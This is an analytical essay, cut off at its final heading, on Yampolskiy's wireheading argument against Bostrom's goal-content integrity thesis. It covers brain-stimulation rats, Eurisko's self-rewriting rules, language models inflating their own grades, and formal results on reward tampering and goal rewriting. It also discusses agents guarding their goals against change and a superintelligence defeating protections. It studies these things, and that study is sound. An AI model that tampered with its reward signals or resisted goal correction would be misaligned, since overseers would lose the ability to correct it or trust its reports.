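# Yampolskiy's Wireheading Argument and the Stability of AI Goals

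## What do Bostrom's claims say about goals, and what is wireheading?

Wireheading is getting the reward for a task without doing the task. A rat that presses a lever to send current into its own brain is wireheading, and so is a chess program that sets its own score to the maximum instead of playing. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) study wireheading because it bears on whether a machine that can alter itself would keep pursuing what its designers built it to pursue.

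The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that almost any intelligent agent has a reason to keep its goals as they are, and that intelligence puts almost no limit on what those goals can be. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed wireheading in machines in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014). He concluded that the problem remains unsolved for machines above a certain capacity, although many people held that rational, self-improving machines would choose not to wirehead. He does not cite Bostrom's 2012 paper or mention its thesis about intelligence and goals, so the challenge to Bostrom is an inference from Yampolskiy's work.

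### Goals, utility and reward

For a machine built to win chess games, winning is its *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. Capturing the opponent's queen is an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues only because that usually helps it win. If another move gives checkmate, the machine will pass up the queen.

A *utility function* expresses a goal as a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, or to each possible history of actions and observations. The agent then picks the actions that make this number as large as it can in expectation, meaning on average, with each outcome weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. For the chess machine, the rule might assign 1 to a won board, −1 to a lost one and 0 to anything else.

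A *reward signal* is a number that the agent receives as feedback. In reinforcement learning, a standard way of training AI systems, a person or a program scores what the agent does, and the agent learns to act in ways that raise the scores. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a chess example in which a judge looks at the board and sends 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a sensor carries the number to the agent.

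Utility and reward are easy to confuse because a designer can define utility in terms of reward. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats reinforcement learning as the special case in which the utility of a history equals the last reward received, or u = r. A designer could instead define the utility of a game-playing machine by the state of the board, with u = 1 if the machine has won. As long as the judge is accurate and the wiring is sound, both rules give a won game the same utility. But if a reward of 1 arrives without a win, it is worth as much as any other 1 under u = r and nothing under the board rule.

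### Bostrom's two claims

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any ...". By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which does not include wisdom or good values. For example, an AI's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate the decimals of pi forever. By the same reasoning, a machine far more intelligent than any human could care only about chess. The thesis, to which Bostrom adds some qualifications, concerns which agents are possible. It does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a machine the goal they intended.

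The other claim is part of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental ones, because a few things are useful for almost any purpose. His list includes staying in existence, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. It also includes *goal-content integrity*, or preventing changes to one's own final goals.

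Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to stop anyone, itself included, from changing them. Suppose an engineer offers to reprogram the chess machine to collect pawns. It would then collect many pawns but win fewer games. Since its goal when it considers the offer is still to win, it has a reason to refuse. The same reasoning applies to goals about sand grains or pi, so Bostrom expects nearly every kind of agent to protect its goals. He credits the underlying idea to earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro, who wrote of "basic drives" in advanced AI systems.

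Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is in one sense more fundamental than survival. A software agent that can copy itself or move to new hardware may have little reason to protect any particular machine, but it still has a reason to make sure its future versions have the same goals.

Bostrom's argument covers only final goals. Instrumental goals change all the time, and they should. For example, a chess machine should drop its attack on the king if it learns that the attack will fail. Bostrom also doesn't treat the reason for preserving final goals as decisive in every case, since he names several situations in which an agent might deliberately change them.

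### The rats

The word "wireheading" goes back to work at McGill University in Montreal, where James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats. According to Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir that reprints Olds's own account, Olds had meant to study a region of the midbrain that controls sleep, but in one rat the electrode missed and landed in a different nerve pathway. When Olds gave this rat a mild current each time it went to a certain corner of a large box, it kept going back. Soon he could steer it to almost any spot by rewarding each step in the right direction with a small shock. He then kept the rat from food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. It received the current halfway down one arm, and it learned to go to that point and stop there without going on to the food.

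The experimenters next let a rat deliver the current to itself by pressing a lever. After two to five minutes of learning, it pressed about once every five seconds. When they switched the current off after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Olds and Milner (1954) reported these results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*.

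Olds (1958) later reported in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that well-fed rats would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, and would tolerate far more painful shocks to the feet than hungry rats would for food. One rat, with an electrode in its hypothalamus, pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

Later accounts are starker than Olds's own review. Yampolskiy, following a secondary source, writes that self-stimulation drove out all interest in sex, sleep, food and water and led to an early death. Olds reported that the effect depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept stimulating themselves for as long as their bodies allowed, but those with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down a good deal when they had the lever all day, which Olds interpreted as real satiation.

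It is also unclear whether the rats enjoyed the stimulation. Researchers first thought that the current caused pleasure, but *Seeking motivation and reward* describes later observations that point to an urge to explore and seek, since the same stimulation makes animals sniff and move about. This hardly matters for the comparison with machines, which requires only a mechanism that normally responds to something useful, such as food, and a way to trigger that mechanism without the useful thing. The comparison doesn't depend on making a computer feel pleasure or pain, which Yampolskiy knows of no way to do.

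### Wireheading in machines

Yampolskiy defines wireheading broadly, as triggering a reward system directly instead of taking the actions in the world that the reward is meant to accompany. He extends the definition to people who counterfeit money and students who break into a school's computer to change their grades. He also lists many ways machines might wirehead. For a comparison with Bostrom, the main question in each case is whether the agent keeps its utility function.

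In *signal tampering*, the agent changes the reward or the evidence that reaches it but leaves its utility function alone. Everitt and Hutter's chess player, once it is intelligent enough, realises that it can modify its sensors so that they always report the maximum reward. Everitt and Hutter describe this with a function d between the judge and the agent. If the judge sends the number x, the agent receives d(x). With a working sensor, d(x) = x, so a loss arrives as −1. After the tampering, d(x) = 1 for every x, so a loss arrives as 1. The agent is still maximising reward, but the reward no longer depends on the results of its chess games.

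An agent can get the same result by altering its observations instead of its reward number. Yampolskiy describes the "delusion box", an idea he takes from Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in which the agent feeds itself pleasing but false observations. A chess machine that judged its success through a camera could hold a picture of a won board in front of the lens. Its reward function would work correctly but give the maximum reward for a game that was never played. Yampolskiy counts television, novels and video games among human delusion boxes.

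*Goal rewriting* replaces the utility function itself with one that is easier to satisfy. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a generally intelligent agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that resets the agent's utility function, and the agent uses it to install a function that always returns 1. Every possible future now has the highest possible utility, so the agent only has to make sure that nobody restores the old function. Yampolskiy's list includes less extreme versions. A machine might start rewarding itself for simple things that would have happened anyway, or raise the reward for each useful action from one point to a million, until it spends all its time adjusting rewards and does no useful work.

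Authors disagree about what "wireheading" covers. Yampolskiy applies it to both tampering and rewriting. Everitt and colleagues reserve it for an agent that subverts the evidence or reward coming from its environment, and they call the chess agent's change of utility function a "hedonistic self-modification". The distinction matters because an agent that has been proven not to rewrite its goals may still tamper with its sensors.

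### Eurisko

Examples of wireheading in real machines were rare when Yampolskiy wrote, and both of his historical cases come from one program, Eurisko. Douglas Lenat described it in *EURISKO* (1983). He had developed it at Stanford University to discover new concepts and rules of thumb in fields such as mathematics, chip design and a war game about fleets of spaceships. Eurisko stored its rules of thumb as data that it could modify, and gave each one a numerical "Worth". The journalist George Johnson explained in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that the program varied and combined what it had and kept whatever scored well, somewhat as evolution does.

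Lenat often left Eurisko running overnight. In a recollection that Yampolskiy quotes, he says he sometimes found it "dead" in the morning. During the night, the program had changed its own rules of judgement so that making no errors counted for as much as making productive discoveries. It could avoid errors by doing nothing, so it did nothing until morning. This was goal rewriting, or something very close to it, because Eurisko had changed its standard of success to one that was trivial to meet.

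The other case concerns a single rule, H59, which quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the highest possible. Lenat and his colleagues could not at first see what was so good about it. They watched it closely and found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Omohundro later called it a "parasite". This is a case of signal tampering, because the rule falsified the record used to judge success but left the standard of success unchanged. Lenat found this hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

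Not every surprising shortcut is wireheading. Eurisko won the national tournament of that war game in 1981 with a bizarre fleet that exploited loopholes in the rules, but Lenat had wanted it to win the tournament.

Yampolskiy calls the two cases interesting mostly as proofs of concept, which seems right. They show that a program with access to its own standards can end up satisfying them without achieving what they were meant to measure. Neither account describes a program that understood what the change would do and chose it for that reason. Bostrom's claims would be in doubt only if a capable agent did that.

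### The apparent conflict

Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity predicts that the chess machine will protect its goal of winning. A chess machine that replaces its utility function with a constant 1 has abandoned that goal. If capable agents typically behave like this, doing deliberately what Eurisko seems to have done by accident, then either the reason Bostrom describes doesn't motivate them or something stronger regularly outweighs it.

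Wireheading seems to be a problem for the orthogonality thesis too. Suppose three agents, one that counts sand, one that calculates pi and one that plays chess, became intelligent enough to discover that they could edit their own utility functions. If they all then installed the same trivial function, their increased intelligence would have led them to the same goal. Bostrom's graph would have agents with every sort of goal at lower levels of intelligence, but agents with only one goal above some level. Yampolskiy does not claim that agents would do this, only that nobody has solved the problem of preventing it.

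## Why does Yampolskiy doubt that capable agents will refuse to wirehead?

The 2014 paper reviews proposals for stopping machines from wireheading. One is to put the reward function out of the machine's reach, as Lenat did with Eurisko's protected code. Yampolskiy expects this to work on early machines, but he thinks a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, would probably break the protection or get someone else to remove it. Another proposal is to rely on competition, since machines that wirehead would stop improving and fall behind, but a superintelligence might have no competitors. If such barriers fail, the machine's goals are safe only if the machine itself wants to keep them.

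Many researchers thought that capable agents would refuse to wirehead. Yampolskiy quotes Stephen Omohundro, Daniel Dewey, Bill Hibbard, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Tim Tyler and Eliezer Yudkowsky, all of whom had written about self-improving machines, and he describes their view as a consensus. They hold that a machine able to predict the effects of changing its goals will judge the change by its current goals, and so will refuse to wirehead. Bostrom's case for goal-content integrity is very close to this, but the four works by Bostrom that Yampolskiy cites all predate it.

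Yampolskiy answers the consensus in under two pages, with four reasons for thinking that the problem is "far from being completely solved".

### Errors in prediction

An agent can refuse harmful changes only if it can tell which ones are harmful. Yampolskiy argues that no agent can always do this, because the universe is chaotic and nobody could compute its future exactly. If an agent judges changes to its reward function with 99% accuracy, which he considers superhuman, one such decision in 100 will be wrong. Since a superintelligent machine will make trillions of decisions a second, he concludes that it "will go astray as soon as it is turned on".

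If each decision has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of getting n decisions right in a row is 0.99ⁿ. For 100 decisions this is 0.37, and for 1,000 it is 0.00004. To have a 99% chance of getting a trillion decisions right, the machine would need an error rate of about one in 100 trillion.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on assumptions that Yampolskiy does not defend. He applies an error rate for self-modifications to the total number of decisions of every kind. A chess machine might evaluate billions of positions between changes to its code, and misjudging a position could at most lose it a game. He also treats the errors as independent. If they all came from one flaw that ruined every decision in one machine out of 100 and was absent from the rest, average accuracy would still be 99%, but 99 of the 100 machines would never make a mistake. Finally,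 he does not consider that an agent could keep a copy of its old code and go back to it if a change turned out badly, although a version with a corrupted goal might not restore it.

The least plausible assumption is that every error corrupts the goal. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 changes, 10 of which would damage its goals, and judges both harmful and harmless changes with 99% accuracy. On average, it will accept 0.1 of the harmful changes and reject 9.9 of the harmless ones. It makes ten mistakes, as Yampolskiy's figure implies, but nearly all of them are missed improvements. The chance that it accepts at least one harmful change is just under 10%, whereas disaster was almost certain under the simple calculation.

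The agent can lower this risk by requiring more evidence to accept a change than to reject one, and by declining any change it cannot assess. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes a similar design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can handle any kind of problem. The system may let its goals evolve at a moderate pace, but it returns to keeping them stable when uncertainty is too high.

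Caution helps less if the agent has to modify itself often. At the rate in the example, it would meet 100 harmful changes among its first 10,000, and its chance of rejecting them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37 again. Any fixed risk per change, however small, makes failure almost certain over enough changes. The agent can avoid this only if the risk keeps shrinking. If the risk started at 1% and halved with every round, the total could never exceed 2%. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a proof of impossibility would need to show, among other things, that no AI can achieve "bounded low cumulative failure probability over many rounds of self-modification". The 99% calculation doesn't show this, because it assumes that the risk stays the same.

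Some errors do build up, though. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent that earns between 0 and 1 units of utility at each step and values a unit one step later at only γ units now. The most it can expect is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ = 0.99. They assumed that the agent chooses slightly badly, so its expected total at the start is below the best possible by at most a small amount ε. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so the loss at that step can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent at first gives up no more than 0.01 out of 100, but after about 920 steps it could have changed itself so badly that it loses the full 100 from then on, which counts for only about 0.01 at the start.

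Tětek and his co-authors found no such growth in agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or too much impatience. They also lose value, but self-modification doesn't make the loss worse, because they never install a successor that looks worse to them. Yampolskiy's argument is about prediction, and this result seems to count against it only if the agent knows exactly what policy each modification would install, as the model assumes. An agent that misread its own new code would be choosing badly in the model's terms, and errors of that kind can compound.

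These results describe the worst case, because the model allows unlimited self-modification and no human correction. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would deteriorate. They leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself, and point out that its reasoning about those errors could contain the same errors.

Yampolskiy later gave a better version of his argument in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), which compares bugs in self-improving software to mutations. A bug that does not hurt performance is hard to detect, so it can survive from one generation to the next while others accumulate. Eventually the program may misjudge its own successors. This version doesn't assume trillions of decisions or independent errors, and it explains why errors might go uncorrected.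 But it doesn't establish how likely these bugs are to affect the program's goal.

### The unlabelled pill

Yudkowsky illustrated the consensus with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he doesn't want people killed. Yampolskiy objects that the example assumes Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does. A real agent would have no label to read. It could analyse the ingredients and try to predict the pill's effect on its body, but a perfect prediction is almost impossible.

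One result he cites is Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given interesting property. An agent can reduce this problem by making only changes that it designed to be easy to check, just as Gandhi can decline to take a strange pill. Yampolskiy accepts in the 2015 article that programs written with a specific goal in mind avoid the problem with Rice's theorem. He also suspects that proving slightly modified code safe would be easier than starting from scratch.

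Yampolskiy's objection is stronger when no single change is as obvious as taking a pill. He notes that most people would object to someone directly changing their values, but usually don't mind when advertising or schooling does it gradually. A machine that learns from experience is also changing all the time, so it could refuse a command to replace its utility function and still fail to notice that a long series of ordinary updates was having a similar effect.

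He adds that the value of a change depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a modification would win the chess machine ten extra games in the first month and lose it two extra games in every later month. After three months the machine is six games ahead, and after a year it is twelve behind. This is a problem only if the machine has no settled way of weighing the near future against the distant future. If it cares about all its games equally, it will reject the change because of the later losses. Humans are less consistent because, as Yampolskiy mentions, they discount hyperbolically, which means they are especially impatient about the immediate future. An agent like this might firmly intend to refuse a tempting change next year and then accept it when the time came.

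### Goal fulfilment in general

Yampolskiy also suggests that if an agent fully understood its own design, it would realise that, whatever its utility function specified, its "overall meta-goal is to pursue goal fulfilment in general". It could then switch to goals that were easier to fulfil.

Understanding its own design does not by itself give an agent a reason to wirehead. Suppose the chess machine discovers that it is a device for maximising whatever utility function is in its memory. That description may be accurate, but the machine's goal could still be either U, the number of chess games it wins, or M, how well it satisfies whatever function is installed. Replacing the function with a constant 1 would maximise M but would be terrible for U. The machine might learn from studying its design which of these it has been maximising, but if it has been maximising U, learning this gives it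 no reason to switch to M. Yampolskiy needs the extra premise that the agent's final goal was M all along.

The premise is more believable for some agents than for others. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that receives many different requests and gets the same reward for satisfying each one, like a bear that does tricks for fish. A simple agent may associate reward with doing what people ask, while a smarter one may notice that it could alter the memory where the reward is stored. The paper calls tampering rational "for an agent that takes reward maximization seriously", a premise that Yampolskiy leaves implicit.

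Given that premise, the conclusion is easy to prove. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) consider an agent whose rewards range from 0 to 1. It can always tamper to get a reward of 1, while honest work gives at most r on average, where r is less than 1. An agent that works honestly for one step therefore loses at least 1 − r on average. It cannot make up the loss later, because it could have had the maximum at every later step anyway. If r is 0.8, for example, each step of honest work loses at least 0.2. The proof requires only that the agent maximise the reward it observes, however intelligent it is.

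Yampolskiy wrote in 2014 that simple reinforcement learners already wirehead because they maximise only the reward signal. Africa and Ting tested something similar with two small language models, which did a task and then graded their own answers. The experimenters used the grade as the reward in one version and rewarded accuracy instead in another. When summarising news articles, the models were overconfident in both versions, but the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, compared with about 0.55 when it wasn't. Mistral-7B still got about 75% of arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades, so wireheading did not always replace doing the task.

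These models learned by trial and error that high grades led to reward, which supports what Yampolskiy wrote about simple systems. Their behavior doesn't show whether a system that understood the difference between its goal and the reward signal would stop caring about the goal.

### People who wirehead

The consensus is that intelligent agents will refuse to wirehead, but Yampolskiy raises the obvious objection that some people take drugs. He argues that people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily, and that for someone with no real goal, wireheading is as valid as any other activity. He also cites a study linking higher intelligence with experimenting with drugs. He explains this link by saying that a more intelligent agent without a set goal will explore more.

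Yampolskiy writes that someone with a goal they would not give up for anything is "essentially wirehead proof", and gives Gandhi and Mother Teresa as examples. He thinks people are more at risk if they have lost a great goal, as when a child dies, or have already achieved one, such as becoming famous. His evidence is mostly anecdotal, and trying a drug is very different from abandoning one's goals.

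Even if the explanation is right, it helps Yampolskiy's opponents. They have in mind agents with a fixed, explicit utility function and no other motivation. A machine that cares only about winning chess games is as committed as Gandhi was. The human comparison would be more worrying if a machine's goals were vague or conflicting, or if it had finished its task. For example, a chess machine that wanted only to win one particular match would lose nothing by its own standard if it rewrote its utility function after winning.

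Yampolskiy kept the comparison in later work. In *Emergence of addictive behaviors in reinforcement learning agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir proposed modelling wireheading as a psychological disorder and looked for addictive behaviour in simple agents playing the video game Snake. But addiction is an awkward model for a deliberate change of goals, since many addicts want to stop. Yampolskiy suggests that willpower is the ability to avoid wireheading, which implies that people sometimes wirehead against their better judgement.

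### Choice and mistake

An agent wireheads by *choice* if it makes a change because it understands that the change will bring reward or satisfaction without the intended achievement. It wireheads by *mistake* if it wrongly expects the change to serve its present goal. Yampolskiy's points about error rates and unlabelled pills concern mistakes. Only his argument about goal fulfilment in general offers a reason why a machine with a definite goal would wirehead by choice, and that argument needs a premise about what the goal is.

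Yampolskiy does not clearly separate wireheading by choice from wireheading by mistake. In his closing section, he writes that the paper has treated wireheading as a potential choice by the agent. Yet his summary of the case against the consensus relies on error. He writes that a smart machine might try to improve its reward mechanism to better achieve its current goal, and corrupt the mechanism by "making a mistake". Such a machine was trying to keep its goal, so the mistake is evidence about its competence rather than its goals.

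A mistake also doesn't usually amount to wireheading. If a bad edit made the chess machine value captured pawns instead of wins, it would still have to play chess to get them. Only some ways of damaging a utility function make it trivially easy to satisfy. Random error is therefore mainly a reason to expect goals to drift. To show that it leads to wireheading, Yampolskiy would need a reason why errors tend to make rewards easy to get.

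Learning may lead agents to wirehead even when doing so earns them less reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, could relieve an artificial need directly instead of solving a task. They relieved the need and left the task unsolved, even though solving it was the best policy at every setting the experimenters checked, presumably because the shortcut was easier to learn. A modest penalty for taking the shortcut restored the intended behaviour.

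Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent that doesn't know it can modify itself may do so by accident and perform badly as a result. Tomasik (2014) suggests that agents may avoid wireheading either because they don't know how to do it or because they are smart enough to see that it would defeat their current values. On this view, the risk of a mistake is greatest when an agent can change its goals but can't yet predict what will happen if it does.

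*Superintelligence and wireheading* argues that even an agent with goals about the real world might wirehead if parts of its algorithm became much more capable while the agent as a whole did not. Eurisko's rule H59 was a primitive example. It raised its own score in a way that harmed the system's record-keeping, and this didn't require a decision by the whole system.

### Yampolskiy's later statements

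In his 2015 article on self-improving software, Yampolskiy summarises his 2014 paper as having concluded that capable self-improving machines "will choose to 'wirehead'", but in the 2014 paper he says only that the problem is unsolved. He was probably being careless and had not changed his mind, since the stronger wording appears in a one-sentence summary with no new argument.

Yampolskiy returned to the subject in a chapter of *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015) whose opening is nearly identical to that of the 2014 paper. Rob interviewed him about the book that August in *Will Machines Have Mental Illness?*. He replied that much depends on how people build the AI, but that "pretty much any intelligent enough system" will work out how to game a reward system. When the 2014 paper was republished as a book chapter, Yampolskiy kept the word "unsolved" in the abstract. In *An AGI Modifying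 Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Yampolskiy, James Miller and Olle Häggström wrote that we can expect an AGI to want to keep its final goal intact.

His argument from error rates has since become part of a broader case that nobody can control superintelligence. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), he compares controlling it to building a "perpetual safety machine", which would need to run without a bug for a hundred years or more. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks that interview into premises, includes the claim that formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, especially for systems that modify themselves. In September 2026, he told the podcast The Great Simplification that safety would require a machine that never has "a single slip up".

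This argument no longer depends on wireheading, but it treats errors much as the 99% calculation did. Fridman objected that getting a system to do something unintended is very different from getting it to harm billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that the damage a system can do grows with its capabilities. That is a good reason to fear a serious error in a very capable machine, but it doesn't show that every error would be serious.

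## Does judging changes by current goals prevent wireheading?

The consensus that Yampolskiy disputes relies on *current-goal evaluation*, which means judging any proposed change, including a change of goals, by the goals one has when choosing. How easy a new goal would be to satisfy makes no difference to that judgment.

### The early arguments

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that almost all systems would protect their utility functions from modification and their measurements of utility from corruption. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro imagines a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it will win in the future. The machine keeps a count of its wins in memory and could raise the count instead of playing. It predicts that a version of itself that did this would spend its time raising the count and would win fewer games, so it rejects the change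 and works to prevent it.

The example depends on Omohundro's condition that the machine's internal model represents chess games and winning correctly. A machine whose utility function referred to the counter would raise the counter directly.

Some people doubt that any machine could pursue wins in the games rather than a higher counter. A commenter on Heinisch's post *Universal agents and utility functions* argued that every physical agent selects behaviour by some internally computed measure, and so will always choose to change the measure. This argument confuses the number the machine would store in future with the number it computes now to make its choice. When the machine considers raising its counter, it applies its present utility function to a predicted future in which the counter stands at a million and it has won no games, and the result is zero. A large number in the future machine's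 memory doesn't raise this result unless the present utility function refers to that memory.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to goal rewriting with the example of Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. From this example he drew a "folk theorem" that rational agents ordinarily modify themselves only in ways that preserve their utility functions. Jürgen Schmidhuber made this a rule of his Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any of its own code. The program may change its utility function only after proving that the change is useful according to its current one.

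Daniel Dewey extended the argument to false memories and altered sensors. His agent's utility depends on its whole history of actions and observations. If the agent holds a picture of a won chess game in front of its camera, the history includes that action, and a "properly designed" utility function will give no weight to what the camera shows afterwards. Such a function is hard to design, because it has to recognise every method of tampering that the agent might discover.

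### Goals about a model of the world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed a way to build such a function. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the model. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. Watching a film changes what he sees without changing what he believes about the dogs.

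In one of his examples, an agent observes a switch that is either on or off. The switch keeps its setting for four steps and is then reset at random, and the agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next setting. It can be certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it used a delusion box to replace what it sees, it would lose track of the switch and its average would fall to 0.5, so it doesn't use the box.

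Hibbard acknowledges that he has examples and not a general proof. In a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation, so it would lose this reason to avoid the box. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and the description may not match anything in that model. For example, the goal "John Smith is healthy" works only if the model comes to contain John Smith and his health. Yampolskiy lists Hibbard's approach as a potential solution but says it is not obvious how to achieve it.

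### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about current-goal evaluation. In their model, an agent at each step chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts the utility of each successive step by a further factor of γ < 1.

Let u be the agent's present utility function, uₖ the utility function it will have after k steps, and hₖ its history up to that point. All three kinds of agent maximise the expected value of a sum, but they differ in which utility function they use and in how they predict their own later moves.

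| Agent | Sum it maximises | Later moves it expects |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | u₁(h₁) + γu₂(h₂) + γ²u₃(h₃) + … | Either of those below; the result is the same |
| Ignorant | u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + … | Those it would choose if it never changed |
| Realistic | u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + … | Those its modified self would choose |

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a chess machine earns 0.6 units of utility per step by playing as well as it can. Its total is 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.6 + …, which equals 0.6/(1 − 0.9), or 6. If it instead replaces its utility function with a constant 1, it makes one more good move and then plays badly, which earns only 0.1 per step by the original function.

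The hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have at that step. After the rewrite, every step scores 1, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Since 10 is more than 6, the agent rewrites its goal. Theorem 14 generalises this result. No step can be worth more than 1, so no plan, not even perfect honest chess, can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and installing the constant function always achieves that maximum.

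The ignorant agent uses its original function but doesn't account for how a rewrite would change the way it plays. It expects a total of 6 whether or not it rewrites the function. Its choice of modification never affects the value it calculates (Theorem 15), because that choice appears nowhere in the future it predicts. It therefore has no reason either to wirehead or to avoid it. If it happens to install the constant function, it will actually get 0.6 for the first move and 0.1 for each later one, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

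The realistic agent foresees this, compares 1.5 with 6, and refuses. It would also refuse a much milder change that lowered its later play from 0.6 to 0.59, since that would be worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 5.9 = 5.91. A different discount factor would change these totals but not the decision, as long as the agent cares about the future at all.

By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original utility function. To prove this, suppose the agent is choosing optimally now and considers a successor that would choose suboptimally after some observation. Keeping its present way of choosing would be better after that observation and at least as good after every other. Because the agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability, the successor has a lower expected value, and the agent won't install it. The successor it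 does install must also choose optimally, and the same argument applies to the next step.

Hibbard had already proved a weaker result. His agent also keeps its utility function, but he assumed that it modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Under that assumption, even an ignorant agent would never modify itself, because it rates no modification as an improvement. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties arbitrarily and show that a realistic agent still makes only harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster while choosing the same actions.

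A realistic agent can also respond sensibly to a change of goals that it cannot stop. In a game from the discussion of Heinisch's post, an agent chooses A or B twice. It values the sequence AA at 10, BB at 1, BA at 0 and AB at −1, but between the two choices a program will swap the values of AA and AB. An agent that ignored the swap would start with A, expecting to get AA. Its altered self would then choose B, producing AB, the worst outcome by the original values. An agent that predicts the swap starts with B, because its altered self will then choose B again. BB is worth only 1, but by the agent's present values it is the best outcome the agent can still bring about.

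### Wireheading with the goal intact

Theorem 16 protects whatever goal the agent has, and that goal might be the reward signal. Suppose the chess machine's utility at each step is the reward it receives, which averages 0.6 if it plays honestly. It finds that it can set its sensor to report 1 at every step. This would leave its utility function unchanged, so judging the change by present goals gives the same result as judging it by future ones. Tampering is worth 10 and honest play is worth 6, so a realistic agent with this goal will tamper.

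The same machine would not replace its utility function with a constant 1, because it would then have no reason to seek reward. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about their chess player, whose goal is reward. A realistic version of it would not reset its utility function, but their result doesn't rule out that it would alter the chess program to report false wins. After tampering, such a machine would have Bostrom's reason to guard its goal of maximising reward, and it would probably guard the altered sensor too. An agent can therefore wirehead while preserving its final goal.

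An agent can prefer tampering even if it isn't certain that tampering will work. Hibbard reproduces an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about an agent that thinks a delusion box exists with probability P. Trying to use the box has an expected reward of at least P per step, because the reward is 1 if the box exists. Honest play has an expected reward of at most rP + (1 − P), where r is the average honest reward in a world with a box and the agent optimistically expects a reward of 1 in a world without one. If r is 0.6, trying the box is better whenever P is above about 0.71. The agent can raise P by exploring.

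Making utility depend on the state of the world instead of the reward does not necessarily prevent wireheading, because the sensor is part of the world. Everitt and Hutter describe a utility function that is defined on states of the world but equals whatever the sensor reports in each state, and an agent with this function will tamper with the sensor. They prove that the incentive disappears if utility depends only on the rest of the world, such as the position on the board. Two futures that differ only in the sensor then have the same utility. If the sensor can affect utility by at most 0.01, the agent can gain at most 0.01 from altering it.

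An agent that is still learning what its goal is can wirehead in another way. Everitt and Hutter imagine a chess player that believes there is a two-thirds chance its designers want it not to lose and a one-third chance they want it to lose. Losing is worth −1 in the first case and 1 in the second, and not losing is worth 0 in both. Under the player's current beliefs, losing has an expected value of −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so it should avoid losing. But if it loses and also rigs its sensor to report 1, it will conclude that its designers wanted it to lose and that losing was worth 1. An agent that judges its actions by what it will believe afterwards will therefore lose on purpose.

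Everitt and Hutter propose forbidding actions for which the rewards the agent expects don't match its current beliefs about the goal. They tested this in a simulation with 20 possible states. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with a falsified reward signal, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states with an unfalsified one. Their proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and they leave longer sequences of decisions for future work.

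### Conditions on the theorem

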